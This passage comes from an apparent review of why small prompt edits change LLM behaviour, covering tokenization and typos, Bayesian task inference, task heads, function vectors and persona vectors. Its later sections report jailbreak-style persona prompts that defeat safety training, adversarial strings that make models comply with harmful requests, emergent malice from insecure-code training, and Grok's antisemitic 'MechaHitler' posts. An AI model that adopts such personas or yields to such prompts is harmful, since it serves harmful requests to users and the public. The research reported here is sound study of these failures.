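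The paper's experiment covers only word replacement, although its subtitle is *When Tokenizer Betrays Reasoning in LLMs*. Ayoobi and colleagues propose testing arithmetic and multi-step reasoning by giving a model the same text split into different tokens. Zheng and colleagues had already run that kind of test.

### Identical text, different tokens

Zheng and colleagues took 20 benchmarks and split the tokens of each prompt at random into smaller ones. The text stayed exactly the same. They also tried using one token per character. The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

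| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, random token splits throughout the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.3% to 81.2%. Losses generally grew as the splits became finer. Changing a space or a capital in a skill file disturbs only one or two tokens, so the effect should usually be far smaller.

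Models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, did much worse and often produced gibberish. They still recognized the words, since Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a re-split word correctly more than 90% of the time both with and without instruction training. But when Zheng and colleagues showed the two versions a re-split word beside a misspelled one, neither could reliably pick out the misspelling. Both versions seem to treat unusual tokens as typing errors, and the one without instruction training seems to imitate those errors in its output.

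A clear separation between prompt and reply prevents this imitation. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on instructions and answers with markers between them, 79% of the words it wrote in response to re-split prompts were correctly spelled common words, compared with 7% when it was trained without markers. Simple "Question:" and "Answer:" labels also worked.

Numbers are an exception to this robustness. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so "1000000" becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as in "1,000,000", raised the 8B model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

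Re-splitting doesn't change the text, so it can help separate the effect of new tokens from the effect of new spelling. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B programming problems with either re-split tokens or typing errors. Both changed the model's internal activity, including in its last layer. The model solved more problems with typing errors than with re-split tokens, and the researchers conclude that much of a typing error's effect comes from the altered text itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because re-splitting also lengthened the prompts more and may have been the larger disturbance.

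### Typing errors and stray spaces in recent models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude averaged 78.6% on the original questions and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 74.0%. Edits to the questions changed these averages by the following number of points:

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
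| Typing errors in about half the words | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Runs of 1 to 10 spaces after about a tenth of the characters | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| 30% of words split in two | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| 30% of words merged with a neighbor | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Spaces around punctuation marks | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Five spaces at each end | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Five line breaks at each end | +1.0 | −0.1 |

These changes are large. A 500-character question would contain about 50 random gaps, some of them inside words, yet Claude lost only 6.5 points. Some smaller models were far more sensitive. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3 8B's by 16.5, compared with 1.9 for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

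The sharpest drop came on a programming benchmark, where edits to words and spacing lowered the success rate of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. This happened because the models often copied the damaged text into their code, writing "numbe r" for a variable called "number", for example, so the program failed even when its logic was right.

Studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust to typing errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), corrupting 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% in a model with 9 billion. Removing capitals and punctuation changed only 0.9% of decisions in an even smaller model. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports noticeable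 losses in both small and large models.

Even a few typing errors can lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typing error in each of 10% of the words in four benchmarks. Hitting a neighboring key lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, and swapping two adjacent letters lowered it to 85.8%. The drops were larger with reasoning mode on, from 90.5% to 75.8% for neighboring keys and 81.8% for swapped letters. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%, while filler words such as "um" lowered it only to 84.0%.

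Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the way typing errors break words into unusual tokens, but their most direct test only weakly supports this. They padded 500 GSM8K problems with neutral words to match the length of the versions with typing errors. Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.2% of the padded problems, 64.2% of those with wrong keys and 68.2% of those with swapped letters. The last two figures are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model at the same error rate solved only 51.8% and 42.0%.

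Another test by Zhu and colleagues shows that breaking up words isn't enough to make a model less accurate. They introduced errors typical of scanned text, in which one character is mistaken for a similar-looking one. These errors broke words into more pieces than swapped letters did, yet Llama 3.3 70B still solved 91% to 93% of math problems, close to its normal 95%. With swapped letters, it solved 79%. The researchers think scanning errors produce pieces the model has seen before. Each condition had only 100 problems.

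The effect of an error depended heavily on where it occurred. Among problems that a model had originally solved, a set of swaps that changed a number made the answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for swaps that changed only words. In another test, errors in the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21.0 points, while errors in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered them by 2.5.

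Swapping the digits of "48" gives "84", which changes the problem, and a model can't recover the original number by reasoning. If it solves the new problem correctly, its answer is still marked wrong. Some of the loss on GSM8K therefore comes from edits that change the meaning rather than from prompt sensitivity. Digit swaps can't explain the losses on tests that involve few numbers, such as a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning on which Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 89.2% to about 72%.

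### What this leaves for system prompts and skill files

The partial token problem arises only when a model must continue text that someone else left unfinished. Code completion is the main case, because a programmer may pause anywhere, even inside a name. Xu and colleagues note that the code editor company Cursor described the problem in January 2025 and asked for solutions. The problem can also arise when a developer writes the opening words of the model's reply.

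Chat formats largely avoid the problem because fixed markers close the user's text before the reply begins, so the model never has to complete the user's last token. A system prompt or skill file is even further from the reply, so deleting a letter at the end of a skill file creates a misspelled word in the middle of the prompt, which models usually understand.

Tokenization is most likely to matter for edits in the middle of a prompt when the model has to use a string exactly. An agent can copy a misspelled file name, command or variable into its next action, and a changed digit can alter a limit or a price. The tests on recent models suggest that one stray space or typing error in an ordinary English sentence will usually have little effect, though it could still change a close decision.

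Tokenization explains even less about changes from one correctly spelled word to another. Any change of wording replaces some tokens, whether or not the model's behavior changes, so the replacement alone can't explain why one edit matters and another doesn't. When Okamoto and colleagues changed "requires" to "recommends", Grok's purchases changed sharply and GPT-OSS's did not, although both words are common and neither splits into unusual tokens. The difference must come from how each model processes the word after tokenization.

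## How the model infers which task it has been given

"Sort these reviews" can mean putting the reviews in order or dividing them into groups. A model has to settle on one reading to write a useful answer, and the rest of the prompt usually helps. Many researchers describe this as statistical inference, with the prompt as evidence about a hidden task. If they are right, replacing one ordinary word with another can redirect a model when the rest of the prompt leaves the task unclear, but should have very little effect when the task is clear.

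### The prompt as evidence

The idea that a model infers its task comes from research on *in-context learning*, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". "A physicist" would also be true, and the prompt never asks for a nationality, but the first two lines each give one.

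Xie and colleagues trace this ability to the documents that models train on. A biography might give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can work out what kind of document the text comes from. The researchers call this hidden property the *concept*, and they write the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

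(The paper has an integral, which allows for a continuous range of concepts.) Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

The weight on each concept depends on its *prior*, which reflects how common the concept was in training, and its *likelihood*, which is how probable the concept makes this particular prompt. Each new example multiplies the likelihood by another factor, so the weight soon concentrates on the concept that best explains all the examples.

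A list of examples is unnatural text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The 2021 paper proves that the most likely answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof also assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much more typical of one concept than of another. Real formatting may not meet this condition. For example, a heading style that occurs mainly in legal documents is evidence of legal writing, even though a person would consider the style cosmetic.

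To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed to learn from the examples when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompt used a concept missing from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. A reasoner who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order, so the models' inference was imperfect even in a setting designed to fit the theory.

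In simple cases, one can calculate how much an example reveals about the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) has models infer whether to add, subtract or multiply two numbers, in arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 16. Each example shows the correct result with probability 0.95 and each of the 16 wrong results with probability 0.05/16. The example "2, 2 → 4" fits addition and multiplication equally well. "5, 3 → 8" fits only addition, so it is 0.95 / (0.05/16) = 304 times as probable if the task is addition as it is if the task is either of the others. If the three tasks start out equally likely, that one example raises the probability of addition from 33% to 99.3%. Five networks trained on this problem made fewer errors as the examples accumulated, and they improved faster when the examples distinguished the tasks more clearly.

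Instructions can be evidence in the same way. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) treats an instruction as a random draw from the many phrasings that go with a task. For two tasks A and B and an instruction i, Bayes' rule then gives

ln [p(A | i) / p(B | i)] = ln [p(A) / p(B)] + ln [p(i | A) / p(i | B)]

Suppose that people write "sort" equally often when they want an order and when they want groups, but write "classify" 20 times as often when they want groups as when they want an order. Replacing "sort" with "classify" then multiplies the odds of grouping by 20. If the rest of the prompt made grouping 10% likely, it becomes 69% likely. Two wordings that a reader accepts as synonyms can therefore have different effects, because people use them in slightly different situations.

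Researchers disagree about how literally to take this account. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that many papers view in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference, but cites Falck and colleagues (2024) as dissenting. It adds that behavior can remain brittle even where a model's internal activity tracks the relevant probabilities. A model might also answer many prompts correctly by copying patterns from recent text. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes testing for this by varying the complexity of the hidden structure. A model that infers the structure should need more evidence when it is more complex, while a model that simply copies should not.

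### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into an equation with four adjustable numbers. They consider a target concept c and its opposite, and they use "belief" for the probability of c. In most of their experiments c is a persona, since a model can infer a character from the prompt as well as a task. The equation is

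log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of examples in the prompt, all of them consistent with c |
| m | Strength of steering toward c (negative values steer away from it) |
| a | Change in log-odds per unit of steering |
| b | Log-odds of c before any examples or steering, which is the prior |
| γ | Strength of the evidence from examples |
| α | How fast additional examples lose value, between 0 and 1 |

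The steering term is based on the assumption that the model encodes c along a direction in its activations, so that a linear probe could recover the log-odds. Steps of equal size along that direction then change the log-odds by the same amount.

An ideal reasoner would gain equally from every example, which would make the last term γN. Language models gain less from later examples. If the nth example adds A/n^α, where A is a constant, the total for N examples is approximately

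∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

and γ is short for A / (1 − α). With α = 0.5, the 100th example adds a tenth as much as the first.

The model favors c once the log-odds rise above 0. Setting them equal to 0 and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted, including narcissism, psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say, after 0 to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree couldn't produce the result. The researchers calculated the probability of each answer from the logits, using 33 steering strengths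 and 100 random sets of examples for each condition.

As examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer changed slowly at first, rose steeply around 50%, and leveled off. Steering toward the persona made the steep rise come after fewer examples. To check the equation, the researchers fitted its four numbers to part of the data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and 0.97 for crossover points.

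The equation did about as well on three other models, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, began to match a persona after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 in a test where the prompt swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for traits that Llama 3.1 8B expresses readily, such as an interest in science.

These good fits support some parts of the theory more than others. The equation amounts to a logistic regression on m and N^(1−α), so any process in which examples and steering add on the log-odds scale would fit equally well, whether or not it was Bayesian. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts rather than individual answers. The pattern fails under strong steering, when the answers move toward 50% regardless of the examples.

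A constructed case shows how the equation could produce large effects from small edits. Let γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and m = 0, so that the log-odds are b + 1.5√N, and suppose an edit raises b from −6 to −4:

| Examples (N) | Probability of c with b = −6 | Probability of c with b = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% |
| 13 | 36% | 80% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The edit adds 2 to the log-odds in every row. With 13 examples, this raises the probability by more than 40 percentage points, and with 50 examples by less than 1. The crossover point falls from 16 examples to about 7.

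Bigelow and colleagues varied the examples and the steering but not the wording, so treating an edit as a change in b extends their model beyond their evidence. An edit might instead change γ, for instance by making the examples easier to interpret. Testing the same edit with different numbers of examples (N) could separate these possibilities. The difference in log-odds between the two wordings should stay constant as N increases if the edit changes b, but grow if it changes γ.

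In the study by Errica and colleagues, rewording the date questions mattered much less once the prompt made clear which category dates belong to. This fits the idea that wording affects which task the model infers. The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because the model's task is to choose a vendor whether the regulation "requires" or "recommends" certification, and the verb changes only how binding the rule is.

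### Attention heads that name the task

The belief dynamics model describes behavior without identifying the parts of the network responsible. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, searched for such parts in 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 17 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. Even on these tasks, accuracy depended on the prompt's wording, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at finding opposites varied by up to a factor of 4.

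Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to translate the output of each attention head into words. For some heads, which they call *lexical task heads*, these words described the task. After "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one head in layer 16 included "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city". After a question about which company makes a product, the same head gave "companies" and "firms". On prompts that asked for opposites, other heads gave "opposite" and "reverse".

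For a head to qualify, at least one of its top ten words must appear on a list of terms that describe the task, and this must happen on at least 10% of the prompts of a given style. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers wrote the lists themselves. To check the lists, they had three commercial models write new ones, which produced similar sets of heads.

Yang and colleagues compared prompts that state the task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that only give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles. The overlap matters because a head could produce "cities" after the first prompt by copying "city", a word the second prompt doesn't contain. The head may still encode the type of answer, a city, rather than the task of naming a capital. That explanation doesn't work for "opposite",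 which describes the relation between two words rather than the answer.

Activation patching showed that the heads influence the answer. The researchers averaged the heads' activity over many prompts for the same task, which removed information about any particular answer. They scaled this average and patched it into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't indicate a task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activity came from instructions or from examples. Activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. Depending on the task, patching recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance.

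The heads also help explain why some wordings fail. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. In 14 of the 17 tasks, both head activity and accuracy rose as the prompt included more examples. This rise would be expected if the heads carried the accumulating evidence in the belief dynamics model, as Yang and colleagues suggest they may.

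A correlation could arise because both measures depend on something else, so the researchers also intervened. On prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, they replaced the activity of the lexical task heads with their average activity on successful prompts. Scaling up this activity corrected some of the answers, which shows that a strong enough task signal can fix some failures. It's weaker evidence that a faint signal caused those failures, because the amplified activity could have overridden a different problem.

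The task signal seems to guide a second group of heads, the *retrieval heads*, whose outputs translate into possible answers. A retrieval head that processes "Japan" might bring up "Tokyo", "Japanese" or "kimonos". When Yang and colleagues amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. Without a strong task signal, the model may fall back on a loose association. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, a Dodge from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes named the film.

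Too much amplification also causes errors. In one experiment, researchers activated heads associated with Python while a model completed JavaScript code. Weak activation had no visible effect, moderate activation made the model switch to Python 90% of the time, and strong activation made it repeat the word "Python". The switch resembles the tipping points in the belief dynamics model, though this experiment varied internal activity rather than wording.

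Most of the detailed results come from an 8-billion-parameter model and from short-answer tasks that can be described in one or two words. An instruction in a real system prompt, such as a rule about when to ask the user for permission, may have no description that short. The logit lens would also miss any task representation that doesn't translate into words.

### When one example suggests another task

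A model can also fail because the prompt activates the wrong task. Yang and colleagues noticed this with the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". They wanted the producer of each product, which for the Bluesmobile is "Dodge", but the model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and "North Korea" can be either its producer or its country of origin.

The researchers compared prompts containing the missile with prompts that replaced it with a clearer example, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for naming a producer, and less strongly, while the heads for naming a country became more active. This is consistent with two tasks competing inside the model, although the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

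Apple is not a country, so "Siri: Apple" all but rules out the country task, while "producer" fits both examples. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would therefore have named the producer. The model may have made the error by giving too much weight to the latest example, or by combining signals from both tasks without checking whether one of them explained the whole prompt.

A second test has a much smaller edit and a larger effect. The model saw two short lists, each with one number chosen from it, and had to choose a number from a third list:

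| | First example | Second example | Rules that fit both | Chose the even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear prompt | [2, 5] → 2 | [3, 4] → 4 | Even number | 94% |
| Ambiguous prompt | [2, 5] → 2 | [4, 3] → 4 | Even number or first number | 0% |

Swapping the 3 and the 4 lowered the success rate from 94% to 0%. Yang and colleagues count the answers to the ambiguous prompt as failures, but choosing the first number fits its examples as well as choosing the even number does. The swap removed the only evidence against the "first number" rule, so it changed the prompt's meaning, and the model's change of behavior was reasonable. The 0% also suggests that the model strongly favors "first" when both rules fit, since a model with no preference would have chosen the even number about half the time.

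The internal evidence is less convincing in this test. The heads that supposedly represent "choose the even number" produced words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could simply describe a list of two numbers.

Someone who writes examples for a system prompt or skill file could make the same mistake without noticing. If every sample report in a skill file is about sales, the examples fit both "write a report in this format" and "write a sales report in this format". Changing one sample to a different subject would rule out the narrower reading.

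### Function vectors

Researchers had already found another form of task representation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started by running a model on prompts with examples of a task and averaging each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might appear with the opposite of some other word, and restored the average output of one head at a time. The head's effect is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer y:

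effect = p(y | shuffled prompt, head restored) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* selects the attention heads with the largest average effects across tasks, such as 10 of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J. The sum of those heads' average outputs on a task is that task's *function vector*.

Adding this vector to the residual stream makes a model perform the task on a single word, with no instruction or examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and doesn't contain the answer itself.

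Function vectors still work in other formats. Todd and colleagues tried 20 templates with different labels and separators. GPT-J's average accuracy on single words was 40.0% with the function vector and 6.2% without it. But accuracy varied considerably between templates, so a model can have the same task signal and still perform better in one format than in another.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to written instructions. The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only 4 in common in Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both function vectors at once usually raised accuracy further, which may partly explain why it helps to give a model both instructions and examples. But adding a single vector twice sometimes worked just as well,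 so part of the benefit comes from a stronger signal rather than different information.

This overlap is much smaller than the 73% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose heads whose outputs translate into task words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods select mostly different heads. A model therefore seems to represent a task in several ways at once, only some of which are shared between instructions and examples. Changing the wording could strengthen one representation without affecting another, which may partly explain why lexical task heads account for so little of the performance on some tasks.

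Punctuation may also play a role. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different positions in prompts with eight examples. The effective ones tended to occur only at the colons just before an answer. If a model gathers task information at a particular punctuation mark, removing or replacing that mark could interfere with how it infers the task. The experiment didn't test such edits, and a model might use whatever mark replaced the colon.

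### Domain terms and explicit verbs

If a vague prompt leaves several tasks open, a more specific prompt should be less sensitive to rewording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026; not the Xie and Liang who proposed the Bayesian account) looked for this pattern in 132,000 prompts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten new versions of each of 12,000 instructions. Two versions reorganized the sentences, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two introduced vague or conditional language, and two added typing errors and other noise. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered every version, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

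For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and the standard deviation of the 11 scores. Instructions with higher means had smaller standard deviations, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation:

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

They call this a scaling law of prompt stability. But much of it could come from the scoring scale. An average close to 100 leaves little room for variation, and a single bad answer among ten good ones both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. The standard deviations also include ordinary run-to-run noise, because the model answered each version only once. The vague versions, which add phrases such as "roughly" or "if applicable", don't always mean quite the same thing as the original.

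The researchers then compared the wording of 3,247 instructions that had both high scores and low variation with that of the rest. The stable, high-scoring instructions more often contained specialized vocabulary, such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "specification", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation". This comparison can't show that the words themselves made the prompts stable. An instruction that contains "algorithm" is probably about programming, and programming questions may have more clear-cut answers.

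An experiment provides better evidence. The researchers built a program that rewrites prompts to add domain terms and explicit directions, and they tested it on 2,000 prompts in each of six areas. These are the scores from the language model judge:

| Area | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
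| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Math | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Variation fell in every area, by 23% to 53%. This fits the inference account, since additional evidence about the task should reduce the effect of the remaining wording. But the program often did more than restate the request. In one example, it turned "Write a python function to sort a list", which allows any sorting method, into a prompt that specified QuickSort. The experiment therefore shows that a more specific request gets more consistent answers, but it is weaker evidence about whether a technical term works better than a plain one with the same meaning.

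Scores for health and creative writing fell even as the answers became more consistent, the opposite of what the supposed scaling law would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the added constraints ruling out some of the best answers along with the worst. A short-story prompt can leave much open on purpose, so a model that responds to it in many different ways hasn't necessarily misunderstood the task.

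## How wording selects the character the model plays

A prompt can specify a task clearly without specifying who is answering. A doctor and an angry forum regular might both explain how a vaccine works, but in different tones and with different opinions added. The character expressed in a model's output is called its *persona*. If a few words are good evidence of a particular persona, adding them to the prompt could change many features of the output at once, including some that the words don't describe.

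### Many characters and one default

Models begin with *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict the next token in text by a vast number of authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to predict what a person in David's position would do. A pre-trained version of Claude had him write a lukewarm reference. Models must make similar predictions to continue forum threads and speeches, so by the end of pre-training they can play many different characters.

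*Post-training* then favors one of these characters. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's weights to make helpful, accurate replies from the Assistant more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines a character the model could already produce. On this view, the model's reply is a prediction of what the Assistant would write next.

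Some of their evidence comes from training experiments in which the wording of the prompts changed the result. Training a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Sabotaging someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, and the training seems to make that character more likely. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is evidence only of following instructions, and the wider change doesn't occur. A system prompt can't alter the model's weights as this training does, but it can also supply evidence about the character. The belief dynamics model, which Bigelow and colleagues fitted mainly to personas, describes how such evidence might add up.

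Certain strings of near-gibberish don't fit this account. They make models comply with harmful requests, although they carry no obvious information about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to flaws in the underlying model that distort the character. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any behavior that doesn't suit the Assistant could be attributed to such a flaw.

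### How researchers find persona directions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of the noise floor audit) identified *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. According to Marks and colleagues, steering a model along these directions causes the matching behavior, and system prompts and examples can also strengthen or weaken them.

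Later studies reuse the method. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied it to Llama 3.2 3B to show people what personality their system prompt would give a chatbot. For empathy, they had another model write five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt asked for "compassion and genuine care", and its opposite asked for "detachment". Llama answered 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job, under each of the ten prompts, for 400 responses in total. A third model rated the empathy of each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded those that didn't match their prompt. The persona vector is Llama's average activation over the remaining empathetic responses minus its average over the detached ones.

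Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, steered models with such vectors by changing the activation h at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so c is the strength of the push as a fraction of that average.

Researchers extracted directions for four traits from copies of OLMo 3 7B saved during pre-training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although the one for humor remained weak even at the end. The early directions still changed the behavior of the finished assistant, which supports the claim that post-training builds on existing personas. But the directions shifted during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means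 unrelated).

Researchers can also take a reading before the model has written anything. Karny and colleagues recorded the activation a at the last token of the system prompt and measured how far it extends along the persona vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

To check this score, they used system prompts written to express a trait at one of five levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, humor and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The score therefore tracks the trait level a prompt was written to express, but the test didn't compare the score with the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show that the score predicts behavior.

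The study also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and that the scores were reliable only when the prompt consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. Wording and punctuation can therefore change the scores even when the requested personality stays the same. It is unclear whether the chatbot's personality changes too.

### Where the default assistant lies

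In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where the default persona sits among other characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and asked 240 questions under each prompt. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most.

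In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the main component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and evaluator. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end, 0.03 from the nearer extreme on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across role-playing responses.

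Steering the models away from the assistant end made them take on roles more fully. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. The axis also comes partly from pre-training. Steering pre-trained models toward the assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with helpful professions such as therapist or consultant.

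Persona prompts can make models much more likely to give harmful responses. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign a character likely to help with a harmful request, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. The smallest change consistent with those ranges is about 3.7 in log-odds. These prompts were designed to defeat safety training, so the results don't show how much a typical edit changes a model's behavior.

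To test whether the position on the axis matters, the researchers prevented it from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the activation's projection on the axis v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests, which is good evidence that leaving the default persona causes some of the harm. But the axis measures only distance from the default. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, yet the demon prompt led to more harmful answers.

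Ordinary conversation also moves models along the axis. The content of a user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on it. Requests for checklists or technical help kept models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. These messages differ in subject as well as wording, so the result doesn't show what a paraphrase would do.

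A prompt can also change a trait without moving the model's activations much along the direction researchers have found for that trait. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), persona prompts changed a rating of emotional warmth by as much as 0.74 but moved the activations along the matching direction by at most 0.055. The two numbers are on different scales, so their ratio means little by itself. But when the researchers steered Llama and Mistral along that direction, the rating and the position moved together, whereas persona prompts could change the rating with much less movement. The prompts probably affect warmth partly through another mechanism, so the fact that steering can produce a trait is weak evidence that wording produces it in the same way.

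The effect of a persona prompt can also fade. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed chatbots with cold or sarcastic personas for 100 turns. The cold persona became warmer in models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and the sarcastic one became less hostile, as both drifted toward each model's default style.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a change to the code that prepares Grok's input had restored a set of deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI said the cause was "independent of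 the underlying language model", according to The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*, so the new behavior came from the text the model received, not from new training.

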